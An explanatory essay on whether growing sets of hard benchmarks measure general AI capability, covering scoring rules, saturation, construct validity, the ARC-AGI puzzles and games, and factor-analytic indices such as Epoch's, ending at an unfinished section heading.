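# Whether a growing set of hard benchmark tasks measures general AI capability

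## How sets of hard tasks are built and what they are meant to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or office assignments. Because systems improve quickly, benchmark builders look for tasks that the best current systems fail, and add harder ones once systems solve those. Much of the evidence about how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the range of human ability, comes from such collections. Researchers disagree about whether these collections can support conclusions this broad.

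### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It described each one by its phenomenon (the ability of interest), the task used to test that ability, the metric that scores the answers, and the claim its builders base on the result. In GSM8K, an older mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly.

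Exact matching played some part in 81% of the benchmarks in that review. It suits a word problem better than a week of office work, and newer tests use more elaborate scoring rules. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine benchmarks, and two of them show how much the scoring rule can affect results. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks about long professional documents, with roughly a dozen criteria for each answer, and an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit. In AutomationBench-AA, a model operates simulated business software. It gets a zero if it breaks a safety rule, and otherwise earns partial credit for each objective it completes. The best scores in October 2026 were 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA. Those figures alone don't show that the documents are harder than the software, since a model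 could meet most of the criteria on most of the documents and still score near zero.

A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same tasks. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a model's score of 60% is better or worse than a competent person's, yet only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included one. The baseline also depends on who takes the test, since specialists and non-specialists will score very differently on a physics exam.

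Many builders also keep some test tasks private, as a held-out set, so that nobody can train a system on them. Once a question is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out material in its index to 40% to make the index harder to game, and in October it raised the weight to 60%.

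The last part is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which handles its memory, tools and actions. A language model by itself only produces text, so to edit a spreadsheet it needs a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. In one test of multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis gives each model up to 500 turns per task and a sealed computer with no internet connection, on which it can run code. The same model can score differently with a different harness or if the tester allows a different amount of computation, so a benchmark score describes a model together with its harness and settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

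### Saturation, and how a set grows

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best systems when they all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call this stagnation. For example, five models might be stuck at 20%, and a new method might separate them again.

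They also propose an index of saturation, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. The formula counts a test of 10,000 questions as having only 100, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. On such a test, the index is about 0.91 if the top five scores run from 95% down to 94%, and about 0.003 if they run from 95% down to 85%. The formula has no term for the test's maximum score, so a cluster of models at a low score can also produce a high value.

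Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they label high or very high saturation. That count is sensitive to how the number of questions enters the formula. When they changed this, around four in five benchmarks moved to a different category, although the ranking stayed much the same. Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in their statistical model, but the rise with age was modest and, taken by itself, not statistically significant. Private test sets appeared to make no difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether secrecy helps. This result also covers only how soon scores bunch together, and a private set may still make each score more trustworthy.

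Saturation is good news if the test covers the ability in question, because scores near the ceiling then mean that systems have mastered it. If the test is shallow, important differences between systems don't show up in the scores. In both cases, comparing the leading systems requires new tasks, and there are three common ways to get them.

One way to keep a set of tasks hard is to make a harder version of the same test, which has happened twice with the ARC-AGI puzzles. A variant that takes less work is to discard the tasks that have become easy. For its October index, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 research-level physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A second way is for organisers to invite outsiders to send in tasks, as with BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. A third is to replace whole tests. In September 2026, Artificial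 Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a demanding science exam, as saturated, and seven weeks later it removed three more tests and added two.

Replacing old tasks keeps a collection useful but changes its scale. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest. On version 5, the difference was 20 points. The same score therefore means different things in different versions, and Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate index to track progress over time on one continuous scale.

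### Three meanings of general capability

People who say a benchmark measures general capability may mean any of three things, and a system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

General AI capability, in its most familiar sense, means high skill on many tasks. Mollick (2026) uses a definition of this type in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describing an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

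A second meaning of general capability is efficient learning, which is how quickly a system learns a task that nobody prepared it for and how much practice it needs. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence in roughly this way. Under this definition, skill that comes from enormous amounts of training counts for little.

The third is the ability to do most paid work, which is close to how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. Besides giving correct answers, a worker has to find out what the client wants, notice mistakes and carry a project through to a result that someone will accept.

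Suppose a developer trains a system called Almanac on millions of worked examples from 200 kinds of exam. On new questions of the same kinds, it averages 95%, higher than most specialists. But it needs 100,000 rounds to play a card game with unfamiliar rules competently, while people need ten. Almanac therefore ranks near the top for skill on many tasks but near the bottom for efficiency of learning. Its place on the third scale depends on the labour market, because it could take over jobs that resemble the exams but would fail in an office where the procedures change every month. A benchmark made up of the 200 exams would show only its 95% average.

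### From a score to a claim about general capability

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI with an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The example starts with the claim that a system answered 15 of 20 Olympiad problems correctly, then moves to the claim that it is proficient in competition-level algebra, and finally to the claim that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. Each claim goes further than the one before and needs its own evidence.

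Benchmark scores can be wrong because answer keys contain errors and graders sometimes reject correct work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in its latest round of reviews, and lacked the information to judge four others. Chance also affects scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the October index, has 66 tasks, and the best model scored 67%. If those tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a model a few points behind may be just as good. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

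Even a correct score may misrepresent a model's ability, for several reasons. A model may get the answer right but lose the point for putting it in the wrong format, and 21% of the reviewed benchmarks required a particular format. The questions may also be a poor sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good result there does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Finally, people may disagree about what the ability is, and nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition.

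Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add that even a simple average depends on a theory of what capability is. An average treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates a hidden ability and accounts for how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly have the same average but can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions. Jo and Wilson do not think one theory is right for every purpose, and they want evaluators to state which one they are using.

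The largest step leads from one ability to general capability. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two inferences from success at Olympiad problems. That the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook is a fairly modest conclusion, because the material overlaps. That it reasons like a human expert is a far bolder one, since human reasoning also includes common sense and the capacity to adapt, about which the Olympiad provides little evidence. They divide the problem into five kinds of validity:

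- **Content validity:** whether the problems cover everything relevant to reasoning.
- **Criterion validity:** whether the scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later results.
- **Construct validity:** whether the test captures reasoning and nothing else.
- **External validity:** whether the result holds in other settings and formats.
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the scores, for instance if developers concentrate on Olympiad problems and neglect other kinds of reasoning.

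A test can be valid in some ways and not in others. For example, an exam may predict results on a similar exam but omit most of what people mean by reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that its score can still support a narrower claim than one about reasoning.

### Leading models in December 2026

By December 2026 leading models could do expert work in many fields, though not reliably enough to replace the experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced complete designs for three electronic devices that worked, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, judged that a business plan by Fable 5.2 would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he also found lapses of taste that the model missed. Hong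 (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees. Many tests from 2025 can no longer rank such models because their builders chose tasks that were hard for the AI of the time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that builders often calibrate benchmarks against the abilities of earlier AI rather than those of people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so later models can improve on that score by at most two percentage points.

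### Four views

Some researchers hold that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find a task that is easy for people but too hard for AI. Others regard each benchmark as a noisy measure of one general ability, which statistical methods can estimate from many scores together. A third group sees general ability as a profile of separate abilities and thinks test builders should plan how to cover each one. The most sceptical researchers hold that no set of tasks, however large or difficult, can measure general capability.

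## The view that AGI is reached when no task easy for people defeats AI

François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, look for tasks that ordinary people can do without training and AI systems cannot. In their view, AGI will be reached when nobody can devise such a task any more. Many other hard benchmarks test expert knowledge instead. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, acknowledged that AI already does many things better than he does, but he thinks it lacks the human ability to generalize from very little.

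### Why learning counts for more than skill

Chollet (2019) made the case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which distinguishes being good at a task from being good at learning. A person who plays chess well learned from a limited number of games, so the skill is evidence of an ability to learn. A computer can play well without that ability, because programmers can write expert knowledge into it or train it on so many games that almost every position resembles one it has already met. ARC Prize describes this as buying skill, either with priors (what is built into a system before it starts to learn) or with training data. The resulting program may play chess very well and be useless at any other game. Chollet concludes that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many new tasks.

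He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far it had to generalize. The formal version takes one task at a time and sets a level of skill that counts as success. Chollet then uses the length of the shortest program that reaches this level as a yardstick for three quantities. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while it learns, so data that it already knew, or that has no bearing on the task, adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If the test situations are just like the training ones, this last quantity is zero, and success earns no credit. Leaving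 weights aside, the credit for a task is:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a card game and end up playing equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. Dividing generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives them different scores. The first system had priors of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had the same priors but needed 1.1 of experience. Its longer training also covered more of the test situations, which lowered its generalization difficulty to 0.3, so it scores 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.25.

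The full measure averages this ratio over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required level, weighting each by its probability. It then averages over the tasks in a chosen range, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. Chollet chooses the range of tasks that people can learn.

Nobody can calculate the result for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI is designed to avoid this problem by holding the denominator constant. If all test-takers start with roughly the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule, differences in score should mostly reflect how well they learn. This fails if developers train their systems on large numbers of similar puzzles.

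*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, suggests that the everyday notion of intelligence may be too broad to reduce to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. The foundation's argument depends on little more than this last point. If people learn new things far more efficiently than a system does, the system lacks something important that people have, whatever else intelligence includes.

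### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. It includes simple counting, symmetry, and the understanding that objects persist and that one shape can lie inside another.

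In a simplified version of one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the top of the first grid has a key with two blocks, a blue one with one hole and a red one with two. Below the key are three grey shapes: a small one with one hole, a medium one with two and a large one with one. In the finished grid, the small shape is blue, the medium one is red and the large one is blue.

A solver might first notice that nothing has moved, which rules out rotating, stacking and resizing. Size doesn't determine the colour either, since the smallest and largest shapes are both blue and the one between them is red. The number of holes does fit, since each grey shape has taken the colour of the block in the key with the same number of holes. In the second pair, the key has green for one hole and yellow for three, and the grey shapes follow this new key. So the solver has to read the key in each grid rather than rely on a fixed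 rule such as "one hole means blue". If the key in the test grid pairs four holes with orange, the solver colours a four-holed shape orange, even though no example contained one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the leading systems of the time had great trouble with symbols whose meaning is defined within the puzzle. Other puzzles in this second version of the benchmark combine several rules or require a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

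The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark made a second version because the first had serious flaws. In the first public competition, in 2020, no entry solved more than 20% of the private puzzles, but together the entries solved 49%. The successful entries mostly tried huge numbers of possible programs until one fitted the examples, which depends more on computing power than on insight. Organisers also reused the 100 private puzzles for four competitions and reported around 10,000 scores on them, and each score could reveal a little about the answers.

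ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, and keeps the fully private set for the final scores in its competition. It also tested people on a much larger scale. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 members of the public worked on candidate puzzles in supervised 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct solution. Every puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people.

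### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals, so the player has to find out what counts as winning.

In the public game ls20, the player steers a block through a maze. A pattern in the corner of the screen serves as a key, and the exit door opens only when the key matches the pattern on the door. Moving over a certain tile changes the key. The player has three lives and a limited supply of moves. A newcomer typically presses a few buttons, sees which shape moves, steps on the tile by accident, notices the change in the corner and guesses what the door is for. Later levels build on these discoveries.

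The foundation's paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the foundation checked that the games were new and could not be won by luck. Two games were probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random button presses could solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the opening level, which serves as a tutorial. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and deliberately different.

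The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people. For each level, the foundation uses roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it as the baseline. It divides this baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

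Suppose the human baselines for the first three levels of a five-level game are 10, 15 and 20 actions. A system completes these levels in 10, 30 and 40 actions, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%. The rule also limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, so a system cannot make up for failure elsewhere by using a trick to win one level in two moves.

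This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the grid puzzles do, because it counts the experience a system needs. It still measures efficiency only partially, because reasoning between moves does not count as an action. A model can think at great length before each move without losing points. The foundation reports the cost of each run separately.

### The residual gap

*ARC-AGI-3* says the whole series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The paper describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Kamradt told Scientific American that the foundation also uses an "observational" definition, by which AGI exists once people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. The two definitions are compatible if the first describes a property of a system and the second describes how people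 would find out that a system has it.

The claim that a system has AGI in this sense covers every skill that people can learn. One good counterexample refutes it, while a success only rules out one possible counterexample. If people can pick up a puzzle in two minutes and an AI system cannot learn it at all, that is therefore strong evidence against AGI, but solving the puzzle would be only weak evidence in favour. The foundation applies this reasoning to its own tests. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI, and Kamradt says that ARC-AGI-1 covers too narrow a domain to measure AGI.

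A failure on an easy task counts against AGI only if the system failed to learn. A model that misreads an unfamiliar file format, or makes a slip that it would correct on a second look, may still have the skill being tested. Successes need a similar check. *PotARCin* (2026), built on ARC-AGI-1, tests whether systems that produce the right grid can reuse the rule in closely related problems. If they cannot, a correct answer is weaker evidence of learning than the ARC Prize Foundation intended.

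### Five years of low scores, then o3

The main historical evidence for this view comes from 2020 to 2024, when language models improved quickly on many benchmarks but slowly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020. Developers then scaled up their models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. The best competition entries scored higher but also improved slowly, from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the start of 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, took this to mean that progress towards AGI had stalled. In their account, models had absorbed more data without getting better at tasks for which they had no data.

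The low scores of language models partly reflect how people used them. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles when asked directly for the answers. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the examples, and scored 43%. This result supports part of the foundation's argument, because the improvement came from searching for a new solution to each puzzle, which the model did not do by itself. It fits less well with the idea that models had gained nothing useful for new tasks since GPT-3, because the method depended on a model that could write and correct code.

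Scores rose in 2024 as competitors adapted their systems to each puzzle during the test, often by training a model further on the puzzle's few examples. The best entry reached 55.5%. In December, OpenAI showed a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize now estimates that these runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, based on the price of a later model, while the ARC-AGI-2 paper estimated $200 and $20,000. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

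Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He took it as confirmation that enlarging the older models alone would not have been enough. But he denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation believes the episode shows that its benchmark detected a real change. Scores stayed low while models mainly grew larger, and rose when models began to reason during the test. Reasoning models later proved useful, especially for programming, which fits that interpretation. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. The model OpenAI released in 2025 was different and scored 53% at its medium setting. By the time of the preview, a large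 ensemble of inexpensive competition entries could also score 81% on the private set, and nobody regards those specialised puzzle-solvers as close to general intelligence. The high scores of 2024 therefore support the foundation's view that passing the benchmark proves little.

The foundation has since described more specifically what AI lacks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models succeed where their training covers the subject and something can check their answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This may overstate the contrast, since human experts also reason best about subjects they know. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to test the difference where prior knowledge helps least, and the leading models all scored below 1% on them at release.

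### Objections and replies

The observational definition depends on people's ability to find tasks that are easy for people but defeat AI. A search may find none because none exist, or because the searchers ran out of time, money or imagination. This is a practical concern, because the developers of ARC-AGI-3 often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. Suppose one in every 1,000 games that people can play would defeat some future system. A studio that produced 414 of these playable games at random, the number of candidates tested with people for ARC-AGI-3, would have a 66% chance of finding none that defeat the system.

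Designers study where systems fail and aim for those weaknesses rather than choosing tasks at random, which improves their odds by an unknown amount. The foundation can reply that the search only tests whether a system learns as efficiently as people do, and that a long, well-funded and unsuccessful search by many independent groups would be good evidence that the system does. That is a reasonable answer, but it turns the observational definition into a test that can be wrong. Confidence that AGI had been reached would then grow gradually, with no definite date when the search ended.

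A different objection is that a system could surpass people in nearly every respect and still fail a trivial task. Such a system might settle open questions in physics, but under a strict reading of the definition, it would not count as AGI if it failed a children's puzzle. Humans have blind spots too. Chollet himself points out that they are good at finding short routes through a set of points but poor at finding long ones, and that they cannot picture four-dimensional space. Beings who could picture it could easily write tasks that were simple for them but impossible for any human, and by the same logic they could deny that humans have general intelligence.

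Chollet replies that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that AGI, as he uses the term, concerns the human range. This makes the standard consistent but also makes it a measure of likeness to people. A system that did not meet the definition could still do most paid work or transform a science, so anyone who wants to know when AI will have large effects needs a different measure. The objection is also weaker against the version of the definition based on learning efficiency, under which an isolated failure matters little if the system can learn the task as quickly as a person would.

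The phrase "easy for people" does not specify which people. Chollet first checked the original puzzles with three people of high IQ, and two people later scored 97% and 98% on the private set. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 online workers, most of whom saw five each. With three attempts per puzzle, the workers averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. About a third of those who worked on the evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, while 16.7% solved none. Still, 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person. Some failures may reflect low effort, since about a quarter of the evaluation group did not finish. When LeGris and colleagues counted the missing answers as failures, the evaluation average was 55.9%, and when they counted them as successes, it was 68.9%.

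ARC-AGI-2 shows a similar gap between individuals and groups. Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95%, but in the foundation's sessions people solved 66% of the puzzle grids they attempted, even excluding puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 likewise means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game, though six or more completed many of them. That minimum is low, since a game that only one person in five could finish would meet it about 62% of the time.

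The foundation has a good answer to part of this. If two strangers can solve a puzzle, that is enough to show that it requires no special training, and performance in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions had no clear relationship with occupation or experience in programming or mathematics. If AGI must cover any skill a human can acquire, it also makes sense to compare AI with the best of a group, because different people pick up different skills. But that is a higher standard than doing what regular people find easy. A system that matched the average tester's score on ARC-AGI-2 would still leave about a third of the puzzles unsolved, and the foundation would count those as part of the gap between AI and people. No individual tester attempted the whole set, so nobody knows whether any one person could meet the standard.

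## The view that many benchmarks together measure one general ability

Researchers who look for one general ability combine results from many benchmarks into a single score, so one newly solved task changes their estimate only a little. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, gives great weight to a single task that is easy for people but that AI can't do.

One reason to combine results is that errors partly cancel. A leaked test inflates the scores of some models, and a faulty answer key lowers the scores of others. If ten tests each have an error of about 10 points in a model's score, and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by only about 3 points. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) similarly argues that several imperfect mathematics tests can together give a sound estimate of mathematical ability. Combining tests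 does not cancel errors that they share.

An average of benchmark scores does not necessarily measure any one thing, since even unrelated quantities can be averaged. The main evidence for a general ability is that models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, including tests that seem to have little in common.

### Spearman and factor analysis

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so someone who does well on vocabulary will probably do better than average on arithmetic too. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, contributes to performance on every test.

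In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) first reviews the evidence from humans. One statistical dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. General scores from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, so the choice of tests matters little for people as long as the set is varied. These general scores also help predict job performance, education and health.

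Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern in test scores from a single mental capacity that would cause it. The pattern could also arise if each test used many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests, or if abilities helped one another to develop. Someone who only wants to predict how a model will do on its next test can rely on the pattern without knowing its cause, but a claim that models have one general ability requires evidence about the cause.

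Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such a pattern. Here are invented scores, in per cent, for six models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2023 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Birch | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Cedar | 2023 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Maple | 2026 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Oak | 2026 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Pine | 2026 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of about 0.90. Factor analysis is a way to estimate how few hidden dimensions could produce these correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. Because these three tests are equally correlated, the best combination weights them equally, and it captures (1 + 2 × 0.90) ÷ 3, or about 93%, of the variation. Each test's loading, which is its correlation with this combined score, is about 0.96.

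The combined score is effectively the average, which is 20 for each older model and 80 for each newer one. The remaining 7% of the variation reflects differences in which subject each model is best at.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links old and new tests

The table above has no gaps, but real collections have many. Krakauer gathered results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the cells, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on old ones. A plain average also stops measuring the same thing when the benchmarks in it change. At the start of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed nine tests in the company's index. Five of them are absent from version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the other four remain only in newer or harder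 versions.

With its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI deals with both problems through item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the idea to chess ratings. Each model has a capability, like a player's rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, like the rating of a chess puzzle. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

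expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models well only if their capability is close to its difficulty.

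An invented example shows how the formula puts old and new tests on one scale. An old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A 2024 model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 130. A 2025 model scores 88%, which corresponds to a capability of 150. Researchers then add a harder test with the same slope, and the 2025 model scores 27%. That score means the model's capability is 10 points below the test's difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 160. A 2026 model takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its capability 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 170.

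The 2026 model is therefore 40 points more capable than the 2024 model, although the two are linked only through the 2025 model and have no test in common. The old test alone would not compare them very well, since the 2026 model would score about 98% on it and a model 20 points better would score only slightly more. The method suits a growing collection because researchers can retire a saturated test and still compare new models with old ones, provided enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

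In practice, Epoch AI has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. One model's score is not enough to estimate both the difficulty and the slope of a new test, so each link needs several models. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end contain little information. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or computing power, so any rise over time comes from the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version with better-justified margins of uncertainty for each estimate.

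A long, continuous scale also has uses that a single test does not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, uses such a scale to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms improve, and look for sudden accelerations, which might follow if AI began to automate AI research.

The links can be weak, however. Anthropic has an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The online profile *Epoch AI* says that too few results connect those private tests to the public ones for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable. Estimates also change when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points, as much as the gap between some leading models.

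### What the factor studies found

The formula represents each model's ability with one number, and factor studies can test whether one is enough. According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied only 29 models and described their abilities with several factors, including one for comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and, Krakauer reports, found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement because they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

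Later studies used newer models or larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used data from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected published results for major models released between 2019 and 2025. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of thousands of open models, as did *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

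| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | One component with 90% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | Largest of five factors has 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
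| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor plus one for each benchmark |

An exploratory analysis derives the factors from the data, while a confirmatory one tests structures that researchers specify in advance. Kearns's 72% is not directly comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report, because it is a share of a smaller total that excludes the variation specific to each task.

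Still, scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Krakauer calculated 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks, and all were positive, with an average of 0.82. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, and a standard check against random data supported a single factor. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on both general ability and something specific to the benchmark. The general factor remained stable when they repeated the analysis with different samples of questions.

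These four results are not independent confirmations. Kearns's 19 tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, and both analyses used the same leaderboard. Many of the leaderboard's entries are small modifications of a few base models, so several thousand entries provide much less information than several thousand separately trained systems would.

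The samples mix weak models with far stronger ones, which helps produce the high percentages, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from them that AI models have more general intelligence than people. Psychologists who gave reading, arithmetic and drawing tests to children aged 5 to 12 would find a very large general factor too, because older children do better at all three.

### Ability or model size

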